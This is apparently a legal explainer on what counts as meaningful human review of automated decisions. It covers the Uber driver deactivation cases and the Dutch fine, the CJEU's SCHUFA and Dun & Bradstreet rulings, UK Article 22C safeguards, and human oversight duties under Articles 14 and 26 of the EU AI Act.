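The other driver had a personal interview before Uber deactivated his account. No one disputed Uber's statement about this, and the court found it plausible enough that a human had really intervened.

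Uber told both courts that two trained specialists investigated each case and had to agree. The District Court accepted this description, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the investigations had made a difference. Using two reviewers did not help Uber on appeal because it could not show what either had done.

An interview with the driver is only a rough indication of a real review. An employee can listen to a driver and then follow the software anyway, and a careful investigator might clear a driver from the trip records alone. The ICO's criteria do not require reviewers to speak to the person before deciding. But both sides can confirm that an interview took place, whereas a driver cannot confirm that someone reviewed the case on a screen. A company that does not interview people would need some other record of what its reviewers considered.

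### What the drivers won

BDK Advokati reads the judgment as a finding that Uber infringed Article 22. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, treats it and two related judgments of the same day as rulings on requests for information. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and the court read this right as covering only decisions made by software alone. It therefore had to determine whether the deactivations were such decisions before it could say what information Uber owed the drivers. The court rejected the request of the driver who had been interviewed.

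Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and the people affected may want an explanation just as much. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company can avoid explaining its algorithm by showing that its human review is real, which gives it a strong reason to exaggerate that review.

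Uber also argued that explaining its fraud detection would reveal trade secrets and help drivers evade it. The court found that refusing to give any explanation was disproportionate, according to Jacob Turner, a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). Uber maintained that its process included "meaningful human review" and said the rulings concerned only a few drivers, whom it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

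In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order in the case of two drivers. Penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber had mainly sent more information about the human review and argued again that the decisions were not automated. The court rejected that argument and said Uber had explained nothing about the part that software did alone.

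### The Dutch regulator's fine

In a separate proceeding, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over software that had blocked drivers' accounts with no human check. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, through the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

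Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority found breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform drivers, and said that Uber had since stopped the violations. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the Article 22 finding to "the complete absence of human intervention".

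Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision by 8 October 2026. Its arguments appear in Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It denied ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the regulator's finding about low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

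The point about permanent deactivations is a question of fact that Uber could win on appeal, but winning it would not settle the issue of temporary ones. When a system decides that a driver has taken an unnecessary detour and blocks the account, the driver stops earning immediately. A human review before permanent deactivation comes too late to prevent that loss. Uber would have to persuade the court that a short suspension does not significantly affect a driver, and that depends on how long the suspensions lasted.

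The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it does not show how many drivers lost income because of suspected fraud. The regulator has not published a total. It based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). The legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion, so the fine is a little under half the maximum.

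A UK platform could now suspend drivers by software if it used no special category data and had a lawful ground, but it would have to give them the Article 22C safeguards.

### SCHUFA and the officer who follows the score

In both Uber cases, the company that ran the software also took action against the driver. Credit scoring often involves two organisations, and each can say the other makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023.

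A German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA about her data and the score, it told her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but would not disclose the weight of each factor, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The regional data protection authority declined to act, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be a decision under Article 22.

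The Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, so the score itself already had a significant effect on the applicant.

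The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, which would not have made that decision, or from the bank, which did not have the information. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, but expressed serious doubts about the relevant provision.

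After the SCHUFA judgment, a nominal human reviewer at the bank makes little difference to the bureau's legal position. Suppose an officer signs every refusal below a score of 500 without checking anything else. Under the older argument, her signature made the refusal a human decision, so Article 22 did not apply. Under SCHUFA, the score is itself an automated decision, made before she sees it, so her signature does not prevent Article 22 from applying. A bank can avoid this result if its officers really weigh the score against other evidence, such as payslips and bank statements, and sometimes lend despite a low score.

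The position is less clear when a conscientious officer reads the whole file, understands the model, and still gives the score great weight because it predicts repayment better than she can. Her involvement is meaningful, but she arguably draws strongly on the score, and the Court did not set a threshold for that. The bureau may be in a worse position than the bank, because its duties depend on how carefully the bank's staff work.

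*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, in light of SCHUFA, an organisation can comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still be taking an automated decision under Article 22. For example, a bank could train its officers to recognise automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, and they could still follow nearly every low score.

### What weight these rulings have in the UK

SCHUFA does not bind UK courts because the Court of Justice decided it after the end of 2020, but section 6 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 allows them to have regard to it where relevant. The Amsterdam judgment comes from a foreign national court, so it is only persuasive authority. The fine is a foreign regulator's decision and is still under appeal.

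The reasoning about symbolic review should carry over to the UK fairly easily. Metikoš traces the test to the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, which said that intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The ICO uses nearly the same words and regards Article 22A as clarifying its earlier position. A UK judge deciding whether a risk team's review was real could therefore ask for the evidence the Amsterdam court wanted, without adopting any Dutch rule.

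SCHUFA is harder to apply because the UK has replaced the text it interprets. Article 22A depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in taking the decision, and the conscientious officer was. A UK bureau could argue that Parliament has chosen this test over the one in SCHUFA. An applicant could reply that nobody at the bureau was involved in producing the score, and that Article 22A(2) requires profiling to be considered. She would still have to show that the score was itself a significant decision. The judgment is likely to matter more in disputes about decisions made before 5 February 2026, to which the old Article 22 still applies. A UK firm that scores customers in the EU has to comply with the judgment in any case.

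### Signs of a token review

The cases and the ICO's test suggest four things to look for in an organisation's records and software:

- Too little time per case. The staff hours do not cover a fair reading of every file, as with the retailer's manager who had ten hours for 1,000 applications.
- Agreement only with rejections. The reviewer questions some of the candidates whom the software favours, but accepts all of its rejections. An overall figure can hide this, so the organisation has to look at the rejected group separately.
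- No access to the underlying data. The reviewer sees a colour or a score but not the answers, trips or payments behind it. An auditor can check this in a few minutes by logging in as a reviewer.
- No power to reverse. The software offers no way to change the result, or the reviewer needs a senior manager's permission that nobody ever gives.

A reviewer who lacks the relevant data or the power to reverse the outcome can hardly take the decision, so either gap is close to conclusive evidence of token review. Having both is much weaker evidence that the review is meaningful. The ICO's hiring manager could read every answer, and Uber's protocols told its staff to look beyond the software's signal. The Amsterdam judgment suggests that review may also be token when the organisation cannot describe its reviewers' qualifications or produce any case that their enquiries decided.

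Review times and override rates need more careful interpretation than the other signs of token review. A quick rejection can be right, but rejecting hundreds of people in an afternoon without opening their files is much harder to defend.

### "The score only supports the decision"

Organisations facing these questions usually answer that their software supports decisions rather than making them. That argument had good support for years. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an article first published in 2019, observed that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement and seemed to escape the Article 22 prohibition. SCHUFA argued similarly that its customers made the decisions.

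The argument is sometimes correct, as another of the ICO's examples shows. Software ranks candidates by their interview answers, and a recruiter then reviews all the scores, profiles and answers. The recruiter also has other material, such as CVs, and decides whether to progress or reject each candidate. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. The software could be identical to the tool in the red, amber and green case study, so a tool's design or marketing cannot establish whether human involvement is meaningful. The ICO had noted earlier that many developers did not intend their scores to be used to make decisions, but then found employers using them that way.

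One way to test the defence is to take someone with a low score and ask what a person did before the rejection went out. If the employer can say only that a manager could have opened the file, the rejection was probably based on the score alone. The employer needs to be able to say that the manager opened the file and what she concluded from it.

The ICO itself may have relied too much on organisations' own descriptions. Its draft impact assessment from March, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. It also cites a survey of businesses that use AI, in which 84% said they check its outputs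 and 67% reported significant checking. But the employers in the recruitment study also believed that their managers were checking, and the ICO found that many of them were probably wrong. The 1% figure is therefore probably too low, although neither document shows by how much.

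## Reviewing a decision after someone challenges it

Article 22C covers each of its four safeguards in a single line and does not explain how a review should work. The detail is in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the ICO's March draft guidance. The final version is due in winter 2026, according to the ICO's *Technology* page.

### From the notice to the challenge

The lender must first send the loan applicant information about the decision, whether or not she asks for it. The information has to be specific to her refusal, so a copy of the privacy notice is not enough. For a loan, the ICO suggests that a person might need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender should also say whether it used profiling and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. It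 must explain how to challenge the decision, and should do so in the same message.

To write such a notice, the lender needs to know why its software refused her. The ICO advises using a system that keeps an audit trail of the key decision points. If the system evaluated alternatives, the ICO says the organisation should understand why it did not choose them. This could help the borrower who was never offered a 12% loan, but only if the pricing model evaluated that rate and rejected it.

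The applicant can then make representations, giving her side and supplying anything the lender missed. Neither Article 22C nor the draft chapter sets a deadline for this. The ICO lets the organisation choose how people make representations, but says the choice depends partly on how quickly they need to reverse or limit the decision's effects, and on their characteristics and needs. For example, an online form may suit most borrowers but be useless to someone who has just lost access to her account.

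Human intervention means that a person reviews the decision and that the decision can change as a result. Spot checks, however careful, do not meet this requirement because the person affected by the decision must be able to start the review.

The right to contest overlaps with the other safeguards. The ICO says only that there must be a way to challenge or appeal, that it need not be complicated, and that people may in practice use all three rights at once. The right to contest presumably adds a response to the person's objection. If a lender reviewed the file thoroughly but never responded to the applicant's argument about her missed payments, it would have provided human intervention but arguably no way to contest the refusal. An email such as "this is wrong, please look again" should be enough to invoke all three rights, since few applicants will know what the rights are called.

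### The reviewer's procedure

The ICO's draft describes a process that a lender could follow in this order:

1. Choose a suitably qualified reviewer who has the authority to alter the decision and understands the system's capabilities, limitations and risks, including bias.
2. Give her all the relevant data and original facts that the system used.
3. Have her consider that material together with any new evidence from the applicant.
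4. Let her decide whether to change the outcome before the lender applies the result of the review.
5. Keep a record of how she reviewed the decision.
6. Respond without undue delay, and at most one month after receiving the request.

The lender can take up to two further months if the request is complex or the applicant has made several. It must tell her about the extension within the first month and explain the reason. The draft uses "must" for the deadline and for the possibility of a different outcome, and "should" for most of the rest.

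The list of qualities for this reviewer is almost the same as the list for someone who takes part in the original decision. One difference is that only the list for original decisions includes understanding the system's "logic". This may be a drafting slip, since a reviewer who does not know how the software weighs a missed payment will struggle to judge whether it did so sensibly in a particular case.

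The draft also says that reviewers should "assess and review any reconsideration of the decision before it is applied". This wording seems to allow software to help reconsider the decision, as long as a person then judges the new result.

Article 22C does not require the reviewer to be independent. The applicant is entitled to intervention "on the part of the controller", so the lender reviews its own software's decision. The article also does not suspend the decision during the review. Many borrowers can tolerate a month's wait, but a driver whose only income comes from a blocked account cannot.

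Ministers could deal with some of this through regulations under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The regulations can set out how and when an organisation must provide each safeguard, so they could include a shorter deadline for urgent cases. They could also specify that a review that only runs the model again does not satisfy Article 22C.

### What a person needs to know before she can object

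In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how much an organisation must explain about an automated assessment. An Austrian phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy, and she asked why.

The agency told CK that it had given some socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019, an Austrian court held that this was not enough, and the ruling became final. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied, although the agency had told CK nothing more. She went to court again. By then there were clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, because the score it had disclosed showed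 very good credit standing.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

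On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, but an organisation must still explain its system, however complex it is. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly give their point of view or contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

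The words "actually applied" matter because CK had seen a favourable score. If the real assessment was different, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real one.

The Court suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome. For a borrower, this is more useful than "equal weighting". If she learns that two fewer missed payments would have got her the loan, she knows which facts to check and what evidence to look for. Research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority gives some support for preferring this to a technical account. People who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average, according to Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025).

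This kind of explanation is harder to produce for a "black box" model, whose own developers may not fully understand its results. Data Protection Report points out that explanations may then be slow, expensive and only approximate. An approximate explanation can lead an applicant to dispute a factor that hardly affected her score. A lender that cannot explain a model's results reliably therefore has a reason to choose a simpler model.

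The Court held that an organisation claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law could not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, because those interests must be weighed case by case. Data Protection Report raises practical questions, including whether regulators and courts have the expertise to assess a scoring model and how a company could appeal against disclosure.

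CK got the answer more than five years after she had won in the Austrian court. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

### How far the ruling matters in the UK

The ruling binds the courts of EU member states, as the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes. UK courts may have regard to it, as they may to SCHUFA, but do not have to follow it.

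A UK court would probably reach a similar result on explanations. The CJEU reasoned that people need to understand a decision in order to contest it, and Article 22C protects the right to contest, as the old Article 22 did. The ICO also says its information safeguard is meant to help people understand and contest decisions. UK applicants are better off in one respect, because the lender has to explain the individual decision without being asked, whereas CK had to invoke the right of access.

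The trade secrets ruling is harder to apply in the UK. The ICO's chapter on safeguards does not mention trade secrets, so it gives lenders no procedure for withholding part of an explanation, and applicants can challenge a claim of secrecy only through a complaint or a lawsuit. A lender that refused to say anything useful would still breach Article 22C(2)(a), which has no exception for commercial secrecy.

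### One refused loan, reviewed twice

Suppose the applicant wanted to borrow £6,000. The lender notifies her that software alone refused the loan, using six months of payslips and two years of credit bureau data. She scored 470, and the lender requires 500. The lender also explains that the model deducted 20 points for each of three missed credit card payments, so she would have scored 510 with only one missed payment.

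She sees at once that she can dispute two of the missed payments, because her bank caused them. On 8 March she sends the lender a letter from the bank admitting this, and asks for a person to look at her application. The lender has until 8 April to respond.

In the inadequate version of the review, a clerk opens the case on 9 March and presses "run again". The data have not changed, so the score is still 470. The clerk replies that "a member of our team has reviewed your application" and that the decision stands. Although a human handled the complaint quickly, he did not read the letter and could not have approved the loan even if he had.

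A more conscientious clerk might delete the two missed payments and rerun the model. The score would rise to 510 and the applicant would get her loan. That is the right result, but she would get it only because 510 is above the cut-off. If her letter had explained only one missed payment, the new score would have been 490, and a clerk who has to follow the score would have refused her again without considering anything else. The review has to include correcting the data, but somebody still has to judge the application.

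In the adequate version, the case goes to a loan officer who has authority to approve loans of up to £10,000. She reads the payslips, the bureau's data and the letter, and checks that the dates in the letter match two of the three missed payments. The third, which was the applicant's own fault, fell in the month the applicant changed jobs, and she has paid on time since. The officer works out that the applicant can afford the repayments and approves the loan. She records what she read, why she accepted the letter and why the third missed payment did not worry her. The lender writes to the applicant on 20 March.

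The officer could have met the same standard and still refused the loan if, for example, the payslips had shown that the repayments would take most of what the applicant had left each month. Since that reason was not in the original notice, a fair lender would let her respond to it before closing the case.

Whatever the outcome, the applicant should also ask the bureau to correct its records, because otherwise the next lender's software will find the same three missed payments.

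### What reversal figures can reveal

The ICO wants organisations to monitor the outcomes of these reviews, because regular reversals may indicate a problem with the system. A lender that records only "upheld" or "overturned" cannot tell whether a reversal points to a problem with the data or the model. If the officer approves the loan because of the bank's letter, the model may be sound and the bureau's data wrong. If she approves it on the same data the software used, the problem is more likely to be the model's weighting.

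The overturn rate is easy to mistake for the system's error rate. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people in a year, 200 of them object, and reviewers reverse 60 refusals. The lender can truthfully report that reviewers overturned 30% of challenged refusals, or 0.6% of all refusals, but neither figure is the error rate. Assuming all 60 reversals were correct, the software made 60 mistakes if nobody else had a good case, and 3,000 if the 9,800 people who didn't object had good cases just as often.

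The true number is probably nearer the lower end, since people with strong evidence have more reason to object. This is only a guess, because someone with an equally strong case may not object if she has poor English, no spare time, or no idea that a person would look at her file.

A low reversal rate is even harder to interpret. If reviewers reversed two of the 200 refusals, the software might be very good, the reviewers might defer to it, or the people with the best cases might never have complained. Reading the files can partly distinguish between these explanations. The first is more believable if reviewers engaged with the new evidence and gave specific reasons for rejecting it than if they used the same paragraph in all 198 cases. If only five people in 10,000 objected, the lender should first check whether its notices told people how to object.

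### How often people object

There is little evidence on how often people use these rights. The ICO's draft impact assessment gives no figure for how many people challenge automated decisions or how many succeed. The ICO also has no reliable count of the people affected, though it thinks such systems probably process millions of people's data. According to the assessment, people may be discouraged from challenging a decision because they don't know that software made it, can't find a clear way to object, or get too little explanation to know what to say.

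Some employers in the ICO's recruitment study had not set up the safeguards. If those employers received no requests for human intervention, they could not infer from this whether rejected candidates were content.

Someone whose request goes unanswered can complain to the ICO, but the complaint may achieve little. Critics called the regulator's new way of sorting complaints a "digital bin", and in June 2026 it faced a threat of legal action over claims that it was "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

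### The argument over replacing prohibition with redress

Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government's description of the 2025 reform as a "more permissive framework" for significant automated decisions. The retailer whose software rejected 900 applicants illustrates the appeal. Reading all those applications before rejecting anyone would take 90 hours. If the retailer lets the software decide and ten people object, a manager can review their cases in one hour, and she spends that hour on the people who think something went wrong.

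The objection to the reform is that the other 890 people get no human attention, and some of them may have been better candidates than the ten who objected. Under redress, the rejected applicant has to notice the mistake, understand it, and spend her own time putting it right. The ICO's impact assessment partly supports this criticism. It acknowledges that when automated decisions go wrong, individuals often bear the consequences, such as delay, stress or an unfair outcome, while the organisation that deployed the system does not, and that people dealing with public bodies often cannot go elsewhere.

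The government estimated that the reform would save businesses about £4.7 million a year in legal advice on deploying AI. That is about £107 a year for each of the 44,000 UK businesses that, according to the ICO, use automated decision-making. The ICO estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organisation £111, a one-off cost. Any larger gains will come from faster and cheaper decisions, which the £4.7 million does not include. The assessment also cites a much larger figure, £1.6 billion from algorithms that detect Universal Credit fraud, but this comes from a 2023 government estimate and so cannot be credited to the reform.

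Defenders of the reform can fairly reply that the old prohibition protected people less than it appeared to. Lenders could often rely on the contract exception, and even under the stricter EU rule, CK spent years trying to get an explanation. But the prohibition made organisations justify automation in advance, which also helped people who would never complain.

Whether redress can replace that depends on how many wrongly refused people object, and neither side has a figure. The ICO could start to supply one by asking a sample of lenders and employers how many people they refused, how many objected and how many won. It has said it will consider how to monitor the effects of its guidance when it finalises the guidance, and organisations that follow the draft will already be keeping records of their reviews.

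## Building and staffing oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to make it possible for people to watch, correct and stop the system while it is running. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to supply those people. For hiring tools, both duties start on 2 December 2027. Oversight under Article 14 does not depend on complaints, which matters because a retailer that reviews only the rejections people complain about may never notice a fault that affects hundreds of other applicants.

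### What the provider has to design for

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The wording, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces with the July 2026 amendments to the Act, mentions interface tools. A provider whose customers can see only a list of results has not met this duty, even if it tests its software thoroughly before release and audits it every year.

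The purpose of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. For a hiring tool, the main remaining risk is discrimination. The provider also has to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. It would struggle to argue that employers relying on scores to make decisions is unforeseeable, because the ICO's recruitment study found employers doing this when the developers had not intended it.

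Article 14(3) requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, uses an insulin pump and a system for awarding social aid as examples. A wrong dose of insulin can injure a patient before a doctor checks the screen, so the pump needs limits and alarms that work immediately. Wrongly refusing aid to a family also causes harm, but an official who finds the mistake the next day can still undo most of it.

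The provider can build oversight measures into the system, leave them to the deployer, or combine the two. For example, it could build in a cap on a pump's hourly dose, or leave the deployer to require that an official read every refusal of aid to a family with young children. Either way, the provider has to identify the measure before it puts the system on the market. A contract term making customers responsible for human oversight isn't enough. Recital 73, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, adds that some systems should have built-in limits that they cannot override.

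### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be able to do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider has to supply the system in a way that enables them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
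- intervene while it is running, or stop it safely.

An overseer of a hiring tool might need to know that the provider tested it only on CVs written in English. She could then question a low score for a translated CV, and notice if such CVs began to fail more often.

The duty on automation bias is modest, because a recruiter can be aware of this bias and still follow every score. AESIA's guide suggests going further, with training that ends in an assessment and a "forced error mode" in which the software deliberately produces wrong results to test whether users notice.

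AESIA suggests helping people interpret the output with explanations that start with the general picture, use language suited to the reader, and describe what would have changed the result. For example, an official awarding aid could see that a family would have qualified if its income had been €100 a month lower. The CJEU suggested the same kind of explanation for people challenging a credit score.

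Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output differ in practice. A recruiter disregards a score if she ignores it and judges the CV herself. She overrides it if she changes "reject" to "interview" before the software acts, and reverses it if she reopens a rejection that the applicant has already received. Reversal is useful only while the job is still open.

The Act gives a "stop" button as an example of how to interrupt a system, and requires that the system halt in a safe state. For a hiring tool, this presumably means that new applications wait in a queue for a person to review. If stopping the tool meant rejecting everyone it had not yet scored, recruiters would have good reason not to stop it.

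AESIA considers that the powers to override the system's output and to stop the system determine how much real oversight there is. Both are necessary, but a recruiter who does not understand a candidate's score has no reason to use either.

### What the deployer has to supply

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article does not define "support", but it presumably includes enough hours, technical help, and managers who accept that hiring will slow down when someone stops the software. A well-trained recruiter with only ten hours to review 1,000 applications would lack this support.

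The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, although it can decide how to organise its own staff. The instructions therefore largely determine how much oversight there is. If they require a recruiter to read every rejection, a retailer whose recruiters read only one in twenty is in breach. Providers have a commercial reason to require less, because employers buy this software to save staff time. But a provider that requires very little has to show that light checks are enough for the risks.

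The deployer must monitor the system while it is in use. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Banks meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, but they must still assign competent people to oversee the system.

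An employer cannot avoid these duties by promising that a recruiter makes every decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) says that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a hiring tool stays high-risk whether or not a person is involved. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that this is because a human reviewer does not change the system's purpose or the area in which it will be used.

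According to Data Protection Report, an employer can become the provider by creating an AI agent to sift CVs or by putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system. A retailer that sets up a general-purpose agent to shortlist applicants could therefore have both the design duties in Article 14 and the staffing duties in Article 26.

### A hiring tool at the provider and the employer

Suppose a software company in Lyon sells a hiring tool to a retailer in Dublin. The tool scores each application out of 100 and rejects everyone below 40 overnight. Neither article prescribes a set of documents and features, but the following would let each company show that it had met its obligations.

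| What the overseer must be able to do | What the provider in Lyon produces | What the retailer in Dublin produces |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the tool | Instructions that state what it tested and where the tool performs badly; a dashboard of rejection rates by job and type of applicant | Named overseers, their training records, and a timetable for checking the dashboard |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training material and practice cases with planted mistakes | Records of who took the practice cases and how they did |
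| Interpret the score | An explanation beside each score of what raised and lowered it | Guidance on what the score can and cannot show for each job |
| Disregard, override or reverse a result | Controls for changing a result and for reopening a rejection | Written authority to use the controls, and enough hours to read files |
| Stop the tool | A stop function that holds new applications in a queue | A list of who may use it, and a plan for reading applications by hand |

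The retailer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, because the tool helps to make decisions about them. If it plans to use the tool on its own staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it must first inform them and their representatives. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for a retailer that hires mainly before Christmas. It could delete one season's logs before the next season begins, and then be unable to compare rejections between the two years.

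Now suppose the provider updates the tool in October. A week later, the overseer in Dublin sees that rejections for warehouse jobs have risen from 60% to 75%. She opens 40 of the rejected applications and finds that the tool has started to count parental leave as unemployment. She stops the tool, reopens the rejections made since the update, and asks colleagues to read new applications by hand. The retailer suspends the tool and reports the problem to the provider and the authority.

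This works only if both companies have done their jobs. If the dashboard had shown only the number of applications processed, she would have had no reason to look. If she had needed permission from a regional manager who was on holiday, the tool would have kept rejecting parents until he came back.

Many employers will find it hard to prove that they have met their oversight duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams tend to point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. A chart might show that the overseer reports to the head of recruitment, but not that she knows how to question a score or has the authority to stop the tool.

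### How much the overseer must understand

Article 14(4) requires overseers to be able to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations, but only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. This leaves open how much they must understand. The Dublin recruiter clearly needs to know more than that a red score means "reject", but doesn't need to be able to rebuild the model.

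AESIA interprets the requirement strictly, saying that overseers must be able to understand capabilities and limitations "in detail", but it accepts that people in different jobs need different information. In its social aid example, the officials who award the money receive a plain-language explanation of how accurate the predictions are and whether similar families get similar results. The technicians receive the same information in technical terms.

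That division seems sensible for hiring too. The recruiter should know which applicants the tool tends to misjudge and what evidence would show that it has. Someone else can know why the model's weights produce the error, provided the recruiter can reach that person quickly. Under the ICO's draft test for UK decisions, a reviewer should also understand the system's "logic", a word that Article 14 does not use. A recruiter who both decides on individual applicants and oversees the tool may therefore need more training in the UK than the AI Act requires.

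### Whether "effective" means a result or an effort

The Lyon company could build every feature in the table and the Dublin retailer could train its staff, and the overseers might still catch only five of 50 planted mistakes in a test. It is unclear whether either company would then have broken the law.

Article 14 probably requires the provider to show that a suitably trained person could realistically catch the system's mistakes, but not to guarantee that an overseer will catch every one. Some of the wording suggests a weaker duty, under which a provider that makes a serious effort complies even if the overseers perform badly. Oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks, and the provider must "enable" people to do certain things. But Article 14(1) also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and it is hard to say this of a system whose trained overseers miss nine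 mistakes in ten.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, similarly define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and is in a position to monitor the system and intervene to "substantially reduce AI-induced risks". They admit that "substantially" is hard to define precisely because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough.

How regulators test for compliance will matter as much as the definition. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The two companies would pass a checklist because the training took place and the stop button exists. An experiment would reveal the 45 missed mistakes, but few regulators could afford to run one for every product.

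Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that an outsider can see only the procedure, such as an overseer's appointment and training, and that this is a poor guide to her ability. He therefore thinks a provider can vouch for the oversight only by promising to pay if it fails. Courts may not enforce such a promise if the sum far exceeds the customer's loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason to enforce a larger sum. He runs a compliance consultancy, so he may gain if companies worry about this, but an overseer's ability is still hard to judge from outside. Planted mistakes are a cheaper way to reduce this difficulty, because they give a regulator some evidence of performance without a full experiment.

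### Whether every output needs a human

Article 14(1) to (4) does not bar an AI system from making a final hiring decision without a qualified human, although the Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) said this would not be allowed. (Four weeks after the EU's postponement had taken effect, the article also gave August 2026 as the start date.) Within Article 14, only paragraph 5, on biometric identification, requires people to confirm each result. If paragraphs 1 to 4 already required this for every system, there would be little need for the requirement in paragraph 5.

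AESIA's guide says that a human must be present at some point in the process. But it also says that being able to intervene in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, and it describes other forms of control, such as monitoring the system's overall activity. Together, these statements suggest that someone must watch the hiring tool, but not that she must read all 1,000 applications.

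Overseers must still be able to override the system "in any particular situation", so it would not be enough for the recruiter to see monthly totals without being able to open individual files. Her checks also need to come soon enough to correct mistakes. A weekly check may be adequate if the retailer keeps vacancies open for a month, because she can still invite a wrongly rejected applicant. If it fills jobs within two days, she would find the mistakes after somebody else had started work.

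### The guidelines and the draft standard

Official guidance so far says little about these questions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk, but not how to oversee them. The guidelines are non-binding, and the consultation on them closed in the summer. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission also planned to issue guidelines during 2026 on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. These should cover Articles 14 and 26, but they had not been issued when the classification draft appeared in May.

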